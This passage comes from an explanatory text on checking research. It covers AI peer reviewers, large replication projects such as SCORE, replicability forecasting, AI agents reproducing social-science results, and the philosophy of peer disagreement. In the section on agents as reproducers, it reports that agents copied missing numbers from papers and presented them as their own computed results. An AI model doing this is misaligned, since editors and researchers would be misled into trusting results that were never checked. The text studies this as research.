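This last result seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, whose AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewers. One likely reason is that King and Worthington used a newer model. Another is that they checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, while Kim's scientists also drew on their knowledge of the subject. The human reviewers also differed, because Kim and colleagues compared the AI systems with the best of several reviewers of each paper.

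King and Worthington point out that two studies of journal manuscripts in 2026 also reached opposite conclusions. In one, on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, ChatGPT's points were less detailed and less varied than the human reviewers'. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews AI systems had written. They scored Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and different measures of quality, so both results could be correct.

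A preference between two reviews is weak evidence of how well either identifies errors. A judge who reads only the reviews cannot notice a flaw that both reviewers missed, and may accept a confident objection that is wrong. Dolan reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it was also given the manuscript, but it would have had to find any flaw missing from both reviews itself. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or what would happen if journals generally switched to AI reviewers. The rapidPeer experts were also asked to help authors revise, without considering whether the paper met a particular journal's standard. The results are therefore much more relevant to advising authors than to deciding what to publish.

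### AI reviewers at conferences

At ICLR in 2025, an AI agent gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews but did not review the papers itself. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that James Zou and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews to receive this feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the agent checked it for problematic comments and suggested improvements. The reviewers knew that the feedback came from a language model and could ignore it, so a bad suggestion could reach an author only if a reviewer adopted it.

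AAAI used an AI system to review all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference, in less than a day and for less than $1 per paper. Every paper also had at least two human reviewers. The organisers clearly labelled the AI reviews and did not allow scores or recommendations in them.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses about individual reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they had not considered. They rated the AI reviews 0.22 points worse for making technical errors and 0.38 points worse for overemphasizing minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

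The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Authors favoured the AI reviews more than committee members did, which may be because only the human reviews came with a score that could get their paper rejected.

The committee members' answers are more informative about errors. Among the members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. An AI review can find real faults without changing anyone's evaluation if the faults are small, if the human reviewers have already found the large ones, or if the committee doesn't trust the review enough to check its claims. The pilot could not distinguish between these explanations. It also could not show whether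 the AI reviews led to better decisions, because every paper received one, so there was no comparison group.

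## Repeating and reanalysing published work

Most reviewers, human or AI, judge a study from its manuscript, which cannot show whether the data produce the reported numbers or whether a new sample would give a similar result. Someone has to reanalyse the data to check the first and collect new data to check the second.

Suppose a paper reports that children who eat breakfast do better at maths. In a reproduction, another researcher repeats the analysis on the same data. Rerunning the original code can expose a number copied wrongly into the paper, but a mistake in the code will produce the same wrong answer again. A researcher who writes new code from the paper's description can catch that mistake too.

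A robustness reanalysis uses the same data but makes different reasonable choices, such as adjusting for parents' income or leaving out children who missed a test. It exposes results that depend on a particular choice, including results the authors reported because they came out well.

A replication tests the claim on other children. It can expose a chance result, and often invented data, because the new results may not match the invented ones. But it can repeat a flaw in the original design. If children who eat breakfast tend to come from richer families and neither study accounts for this, both will find the association, and researchers may wrongly attribute it to breakfast. The confirmations of N-rays also repeated a flaw in the original experiments.

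### Running the same analysis again

The broadest evidence on how often findings pass these checks comes from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, covering psychology, economics, political science, education, sociology, business and related fields. *Nature* published the main results in April 2026.

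Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 of the papers and, if they could not find the data online, emailed the authors. They obtained the authors' data for 24% of the papers. The rate ranged by field from 54% in political science to 3% in education. For some other papers, they could rebuild the dataset from public sources, such as a census.

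Analysts then tested 143 papers. They reproduced 54% precisely, meaning that every statistic they checked matched, and 74% at least approximately. An approximate match had to come within 15% of the reported values, and within .05 for p-values. This is fairly generous, since a reported p-value of .03 could come out as .07, which is no longer significant, and still count. Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared:

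| What the analysts had | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 77% | 91% |
| Authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Public source data only | 11% | 38% |

Missing data was a bigger obstacle than wrong numbers. If papers with no obtainable data count as failures, the analysts verified only 17.5% of the 600. Many of the others may be accurate, but nobody can check them without the data.

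A failed reproduction doesn't prove the paper is wrong either. The analyst may have had a different version of the data, made a mistake, or guessed wrongly at a step the paper describes vaguely. The low figures in the last row are probably due in large part to such guesses, because those analysts had to reconstruct both the dataset and the code.

More recent papers may do better. In the sample, authors' data were available for 16% of papers in journals without a sharing policy and for at least 66% in journals with one. By mid-2025, 52% of the 62 journals required authors to share data, up from 27% in 2018, and 19% checked reproducibility themselves before publication, up from 3%.

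### Letting other analysts choose

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Aczel and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the data for each claim to at least five analysts, who decided independently how to test it. The team compared results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

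Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d), and 57% came within 0.20. The analyst still reached the same conclusion as the paper in 74% of reanalyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

Other researchers assessed whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate, so incompetence is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. The disagreement does not establish that the original authors chose badly, but it means that a paper with a single analysis usually leaves out a source of uncertainty. The margin of error reflects the limited number of participants, but not how much the answer would have changed if a different competent person had analysed the data.

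### Collecting new data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. Independent reviewers criticised each replication team's plan, as did at least one of the original authors if they agreed to take part. The team then preregistered the plan and did the research.

The most common criterion for replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction, and 49.3% of the papers met it. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect when repeated, and 9.7% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Where a team tested several claims from one paper, each claim counted as a fraction of a paper. Replication rates in the six broad fields ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but these differences could easily be due to chance, since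 only 13 of the papers were in education.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Effects would shrink somewhat in replications even if every researcher were honest and careful. In a study of 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size that finds a significant positive correlation will report at least about twice the true value. Journals that mostly print significant results will therefore print exaggerated ones, and a larger replication will bring the estimate back down.

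### Thirteen ways to define success

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures of success to the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table helps to explain this range by applying five of the measures to an invented case. An original study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.10. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true values compatible with a study's data.

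| Measure | Does the invented case pass? | Papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined give a significant effect | Yes | 74.8% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Yes (p = .025) | 49.3% |
| The replication's estimate lies in the original's confidence interval | Yes (0.06 to 0.43) | 38.6% |
| The replication data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | No | 35.5% |
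| The original estimate lies in the replication's confidence interval | No (0.01 to 0.19) | 28.6% |

Combining the studies is lenient, because every original result was positive and pushes the combined result toward a positive finding. The test in the last row is harsh, because it fails a replication that finds a real but smaller effect, or even a larger one. The measures also covered somewhat different sets of papers, because some require statistics that not every study provides.

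Which measure to use depends on the decision. A psychologist who wants to know whether an effect exists can reasonably look at significance. A ministry deciding whether to pay for school breakfasts needs to know the size of the effect, so it should worry more about the last row than the first. Neither measure settles much about a single study, and Tyner and colleagues expect that whether a particular finding replicated will matter less as more studies accumulate.

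### What a failed replication establishes

Replications can miss true effects. Those in SCORE had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but the original effects were probably exaggerated. The median replication sample was 545, and a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time. Some findings that failed to replicate may therefore be real but much weaker than originally reported.

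A replication may also differ from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of whatever country the participants live in. Whichever they choose, they assume that the change doesn't affect the claim. If the effect doesn't appear, a defender of the original study can blame that assumption, which is Duhem's problem again. Popper's rule is a sensible reply. The defender should say under what conditions the effect will return, and somebody should test that.

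These excuses have limits. In the imaginary field described earlier, 125 positive results included 80 true findings and 45 false ones. If researchers tried to replicate all of them, with studies that detect a true effect 90% of the time, eight true findings would fail, along with about 43 false ones. A finding that failed would have a 16% chance of being true, compared with 64% before the attempt. It would be unwise to build a research programme on such a finding without further evidence, although the failed replication doesn't refute it.

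### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Replications are slow and expensive, so it would help to know which ones are most worth running. SCORE used two methods to collect people's forecasts of whether a study would replicate. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets that paid out according to whether the study replicated, and the organisers read the prices as probabilities. In repliCATS, small groups discussed a claim, and the organisers then combined the members' individual estimates.

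*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts from prediction markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. At best, the markets classified 76% of outcomes correctly and repliCATS 78%; the medians were 73% and 68%. With so few replications, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 or 15 percentage points. People can evidently predict to some extent which findings will replicate, but the data don't show which method is better.

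SCORE's three automated methods did worse. One was a market in which software agents traded, and the others drew on features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), who describe the methods in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, designed them to predict the human experts' assessments. The methods did this modestly well, but they failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

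A public competition has since tested newer systems. Entrants could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results*. They gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). Forecasting 50% for every claim scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster must score lower than that.

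The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares the three rounds. The last column shows the difference in replication rate between the fifth of claims the systems rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference, highest-rated minus lowest-rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
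| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

The teams did very well in the second round, possibly because they had by then received the outcomes of the first round, which came from the same programme. In the third round the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and nearly half the teams did worse than someone who always said 50%. With 41 claims, luck could account for part of that. The results also count only each team's best set of predictions, chosen once the outcomes were known, which makes all the teams look better than they were.

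The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the threshold for automated forecasts to become a viable way to assess research. A weaker forecast would still save effort when used to choose which studies to replicate first, but it would be a poor reason to reject a paper, since 29% of the claims that the systems rated lowest in the third round replicated.

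### Whether researchers take notice

A failed replication corrects an error only if people act on it, and citations suggest that many do not. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a large project had tried to replicate by 2015. Compared with a successful replication, a failed one reduced later citations of the original by 5% to 9%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

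Those replications were all published in a single article, so authors could easily have overlooked the one that concerned them. But in 2021 Tom Hardwicke and colleagues found much the same for four prominent findings. Many laboratories had jointly tried and failed to replicate each one. Favourable citations fell only slightly, and most articles citing the original study did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half argued in its defence.

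In *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies* (2021), Alex McDiarmid and colleagues asked psychologists how strong they thought various effects were, before and after large replication projects reported on them. The psychologists' estimates moved towards the new results about as much as they had predicted, but less than Bayesian updating would require of someone who trusted the replications. McDiarmid's team found no sign that the psychologists judged a replication more harshly when it contradicted their beliefs.

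Together, these studies suggest that ignorance of the replications does at least as much harm as stubbornness. The ignorance should be fairly easy to fix, because an AI reviewer that already retrieves the papers a manuscript cites could also search for attempts to replicate them and tell the author what it found.

### AI agents as reproducers

The first large experiment on using AI to reproduce research had discouraging results. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. All the teams tried to reproduce published social science results, find errors in the code and propose robustness checks.

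The human-only teams reproduced 94% of results, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors of every kind. The human-only teams found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams despite similar reproduction rates, so an assistant that helps people reproduce results does not necessarily help them find errors in the code.

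The article appeared in a journal in June 2026, but a version was circulating by January 2025, and Brodeur and colleagues regard the AI-led result as a lower bound. Agents have improved a lot since then. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests how well agents reproduce results from authors' code and data, the best agent scored 19% in 2024, and a later one using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51%.

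*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a new test of 221 tasks from 54 papers, with titles and authors' names removed. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got everything right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got everything right for 35.8% of the papers. Much of the difference came from mundane obstacles that Claude Code always got past, such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer.

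Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on CORE-Bench's social science tasks. Both scored 100% when they could see the papers' identifying details. With those details hidden, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex 77%. When the details were visible, the agents may have been recalling or inferring some of the answers instead of computing them.

These scores measure whether an agent can get published code to run. For all but ten tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results they had already reproduced by hand, so there were almost no errors for a critic to find. In the other ten, necessary data or code was missing, and the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. The table shows how often the agents gave that answer.

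| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code, where available | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, plus the paper and a request to match its results | 70% | 60% |

When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied missing numbers from it and presented them as their own. An editor who received such a report would believe the agent had confirmed a result it had never tested. The mildly worded request to match the paper asked for "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and for whichever came closest to the published results. This request seems to have misled Codex, but Claude Code seems to have done no worse with it than with the paper alone. Ten tasks are too few to be sure.

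### Agents that write their own analysis

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, designed their system to guard against this danger. In early versions, agents that could see the published results often copied them. In the final version, one model extracts a description of the methods from the paper and blanks out every number in the tables. An agent then receives only that description, the empty tables and the data, and writes the analysis from scratch. Separate checks look for forbidden files and for numbers that were typed in rather than calculated.

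The team used 48 economics and political science papers that people had already verified. The three agents whose results agreed best with the originals correctly identified the direction of an effect about 85% to 91% of the time. For the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, over 80% of estimates fell within the original's margin of error. Most discrepancies arose because the paper described its method incompletely or its code did something different from what it described. Agents' mistakes were a smaller cause. An agent of this kind could therefore help authors test, before they submit, whether a stranger could follow their methods section.

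A third study allows a comparison between AI models and human analysts on the same claims. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies, and ran it five times on each. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. Of those, it reached the paper's conclusion in 80% and came within 0.05 of the original effect size (d) in 24%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, gave similar results.

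Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies for SCORE. Here Claude reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for the humans, and came within 0.05 of the original effect in 40%, compared with 28%. (The human percentages differ from SCORE's own because Holtdirk and colleagues counted studies, not individual reanalyses.)

Agreement with the original conclusions doesn't show that Claude was the better analyst, because a critic that endorsed every paper without opening the data would agree 100% of the time. Claude had to test the claim as the paper stated it, while the human reanalysts could use whatever approach they thought best, and Holtdirk and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as a contest. Claude's estimates correlated moderately with the published effects (0.46) and hardly at all with the human reanalysts' estimates (0.11). Claude may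 have followed the original method more faithfully, or it may have absorbed something about these papers in training, although a test for memorised results found little sign of that.

The first explanation is less convincing because Claude did about as well when Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, and nearly as well when it saw only the abstract. It seems to have relied mainly on the claim and the layout of the dataset, which often suggest an obvious analysis. A typical researcher might do the same, but this doesn't check whether the authors did what they said they did.

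To test these agents as critics, someone would have to give them a mix of sound studies and studies with known errors in the data or code, then count the detections and false alarms. Brodeur and colleagues came closest to this by counting coding errors, the measure on which AI assistance did worst. Until someone repeats their comparison with current agents, high reproduction scores mainly justify using agents for a first pass, with people examining the cases where the numbers disagree. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5, so a journal could afford a first pass on every paper with data.

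### Where agents still need other people

Agents can already do some of the work of replication, because a replication doesn't always require new measurements. In SCORE, 66 of the 164 papers had replications that used existing data the original authors had not used, such as another year of a survey. An agent could in principle find such data and run the test. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt this for 39 claims, without supplying the new data, and awarded partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints.

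AI agents can also run some experiments on people. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system of agents that carried out an online psychology study with human participants, from hypothesis to manuscript. When the researchers restarted one study five more times from the same question, the agents designed the analysis differently each time but reached the same broad conclusion. For a simple online experiment, then, an agent mainly needs a budget, ethical approval and people willing to take part.

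Experiments that involve physical objects are harder for an AI agent to repeat. An agent without a laboratory cannot grow cells, examine patients or take a prism out of a beam in the dark. It can propose these steps and analyse the results, but it depends on somebody else's account of what happened, so it is badly placed to detect the kind of error that Wood found at Nancy.

### Simulated participants

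Researchers who are short of participants may be tempted to have a language model play them. The researcher tells the model that it is, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, presents the experiment and records the answer, then repeats this with hundreds of other characters.

In *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments* (2025), Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments, using three models from before 2025 as simulated participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, far above the replication rate in SCORE. But where the human study had found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. The models were therefore about as likely to show an effect whether or not real people had shown it, so a positive result from them provided almost no evidence about the effect in people. Some of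 the human studies may have missed real effects, but it is very unlikely that so many did.

Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4, but even its predictions correlated 0.85 with the measured effects in 70 American survey experiments, according to a 2024 working paper by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. The correlation was just as high for experiments that had not been published when the model was trained, so memorised results can't explain it. That impressive record is a good reason to consult such a model before choosing which experiments to run.

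A simulated result is still a forecast, and the only way to know whether it is accurate is to ask real people. A model's answers come from its training text, which includes published studies and what others have written about them. If hundreds of articles have repeated a false finding, the model may well have learnt to answer as though it were true. A model trained on the French physics journals of 1904, for example, would probably have predicted that N-rays make a spark brighter, although N-rays do not exist. Simulating a thousand more participants makes the average answer more precise and the p-value smaller, but it adds no observation of any person.

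## Disagreement between scientists and studies designed by opponents

Competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data, as the analysts in SCORE often did. A scientist who learns that an equally capable colleague disagrees has some evidence that one of them is mistaken, but it could be either. Philosophers disagree about how much each should then revise their view towards the other's. If scientists agree too soon, the community may stop testing an idea that deserved more work.

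### Splitting the bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the standard example. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and share the total equally. Two of them calculate the shares in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other. They are epistemic peers on this question, meaning they have about the same evidence and competence.

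Christensen thinks each person should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely. Suppose both people are normally right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Both are wrong only 0.01% of the time, so once they know they disagree, each answer has a probability of just under 50%. If they had agreed, their confidence should have risen to about 99.99%.

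This conciliatory position is called the equal weight view. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that denying it leads to absurdity. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident, in every disagreement, that the other had made the mistake. After a hundred disagreements, the first friend would conclude that the other had made about seventy of the mistakes and was worse at arithmetic, although nobody had checked any of the bills.

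Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose their shared evidence supports 20% confidence in a hypothesis. One person reads it correctly and is 20% confident, while the other misreads it and is 80% confident. The equal weight view tells both to settle on 50%. If the evidence supports 30% but both misread it, one at 70% and the other at 90%, the view implies that 80% is reasonable. A defender can reply that splitting the difference corrects only for the disagreement and does not excuse the original misreading. Kelly answers that two people could then have the same evidence and the same confidence while only one of them was reasonable, which he thinks must be wrong.

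Kelly's own view, the "total evidence view", is that what each person should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. If the bill was $179, it comes to $214.80 with the tip, and a fifth of that is $42.96. The friend who said $43 therefore had better reason to keep that answer than the friend who said $45 had to keep theirs.

But the friend who made the mistake may feel just as sure. Christensen points out that before doing the sum, both would have said that, if they disagreed, each was equally likely to be wrong. They also knew that each would have reasoning that seemed convincing. Kelly replies that bad reasoning can feel like good reasoning without being as good. He accepts that the person who is right should still become somewhat less confident. For example, a mathematician with a valid proof should become less certain if colleague after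 colleague calls it unsound. If enough peers judge independently, their opinions can outweigh all the other evidence.

Both philosophers agree that if the second friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the first friend can dismiss the answer. Kelly says this is because the evidence against $450 is overwhelming. Christensen can't give that reason, because he requires people to judge who is more likely to have made a mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. He says instead that checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the second friend evidently didn't check.

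The equal weight view also seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that not every philosopher accepts the view, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. Christensen told 3:16 AM, a philosophy interview site, that he is less confident because of this, but suspects he is still "a bit more confident" than his theory permits.

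The equal weight view is most convincing where people have track records, as the friends do. Scientists who defend rival theories seldom have a record of settled disputes that would show whether they are peers. They may also weigh the same evidence differently, for example if one cares more about simplicity and the other about fit with the data. On either view, a disagreement is a good reason to check again, and the friends would do better to use a calculator than to settle on $44.

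### When quick agreement does harm

A scientist can work on a theory without being confident that it is true. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community may do best when some members pursue the less promising option.

Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. If all ten use the better of two methods, they have a 70% chance of success. If two of them switch to the other method, the better method's chance falls only to 68%, because the last two chemists were adding little. The other method then has a 20% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.32 × 0.80, or about 74%. But if each chemist chose the method more likely to work, nobody would switch.

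Kitcher's solution relies on the chemists' ambition. When all ten use the better method, each has a 7% chance of getting the credit. If two switch to the other method, each of them has about a 10% chance, ignoring cases where both methods succeed. Chemists who want fame may therefore divide the work better than chemists who care only about the truth, provided that they can roughly judge the odds and their colleagues reward whoever succeeds.

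The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined what happens when scientists learn from one another's results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a computer model in which, to give it a medical setting, doctors choose between an old drug that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for 50.1%. The doctors know the old drug's success rate but think the new drug's rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. The simulation then runs as follows:

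1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Each gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think better.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to, and updates their confidence by Bayes's theorem.
4. They repeat the last two steps until all of them use the old drug, in which case they learn nothing more about the new one, or all are nearly certain that the new drug is better.

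The drugs are so similar that the new one will look worse than the old one in about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the new drug. If the doctors sit in a circle and each sees only two neighbours' results, some are likely to miss the poor results and keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better drug.

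*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with different numbers, and the advantage mostly disappeared. With ten doctors and a new drug that worked 51% of the time, the circle chose correctly less than two percentage points more often than the fully connected group. At 52.5% the difference was zero, because a batch of 1,000 then misleads only about 5% of the time, and ten doctors who pool their batches almost never choose wrongly. A larger community also helps the fully connected group. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, it was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the circle was always right but took 1,977.

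In this model, therefore, less communication helps only when the problem is hard, the community is small and the data are scarce. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest there are better remedies, such as doctors who stubbornly keep testing both drugs.

Historical evidence that too much communication harms science is also weak. Zollman's example was the stomach ulcer. On the usual account, a 1954 study of 1,180 people found no bacteria in the stomach, and its fame led researchers to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that causes most ulcers. But Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before the 1954 study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They doubt that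 historians will easily find another example of such harm.

The more general claim, that a community gains from keeping several options open for a while, has held up better. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that models and laboratory experiments consistently show this for difficult problems. In several of the experiments, groups searching for a good solution did better when members saw less of one another's work. But Wu and O'Connor warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that whatever keeps scientists from agreeing too early can also keep them from agreeing once the better theory is clear.

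What scientists tell one another also affects which theories they come to prefer. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated investigators who each held two theories of combustion, the old phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory. Half observed how much gas a burning substance took up, and half observed how its weight changed. The gas observers kept preferring phlogiston when the investigators shared only what each theory predicted, but both groups came to prefer oxygen when they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory.

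### Other people's reasons

Disagreement may also improve reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for argument, so that people could persuade others and avoid being misled by them. If so, people would be expected to be lazy and biased when producing reasons for their own opinions but more demanding when assessing other people's reasons.

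Much of their evidence comes from another of Peter Wason's puzzles, the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The player must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

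David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 students in 1998. Only 9% of the 32 who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, a group of five or six has about a 40% chance of including one who can. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that discussion produced the answer in some of them. The 40% figure is rough, though, because it is based on only three students who solved the task alone.

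A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested the asymmetry more directly. Participants gave reasons for their answers to logic problems and then judged what they thought were other people's reasons, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had made minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

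These results strongly support giving a claim to someone who doubts it. They are less informative about disputes in which nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Once someone in a group explains why the 7 card is correct, the others can see it, but rival scientists may argue for years about what an experiment was supposed to show.

### Opponents who work together

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together, after agreeing what results would count against each of them. The term comes from a 2001 paper by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda who was concerned about social justice, and found that most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that some people misunderstood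 the word "and", and that the error would disappear if the question asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description. Kahneman disagreed, and Mellers acted as arbiter.

The three also set out a procedure for others. The opponents first find a question on which their theories predict different results and design a test that both consider fair. Before anyone collects data, each says which results would change their mind and how they would interpret an unwelcome one. The arbiter records these statements, so nobody can misremember them later, and keeps control of the data. Because people tend to notice a study's flaws once they dislike its results, the opponents accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another. All of them sign the paper, but the arbiter can publish with one side if the other withdraws.

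Researchers who preregister a study still choose how to test their own theory and could choose an easy test, whereas an opponent has good reason to insist on a hard one.

### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration is Cogitate, which tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's proponents think the relevant network lies mainly towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is essential to this broadcast.

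In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out a plan for testing two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, before the results were published. Leading proponents of both theories were among the authors. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

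The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for half a second, one second or a second and a half, while watching for a few targets. The team scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which shows where the brain is active, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which shows more precisely when. The other 34 were patients who had electrodes inside their skulls. The theories made opposing predictions about three questions:

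| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what the person sees? | Predicted the back of the brain. They found both the type of picture and the direction a face was pointing there. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. They found the type of picture there, but no reliable sign of a face's direction. |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture lasted. Some electrodes showed it, but information about a face's direction faded after half a second. | Predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both in the planned analysis. |
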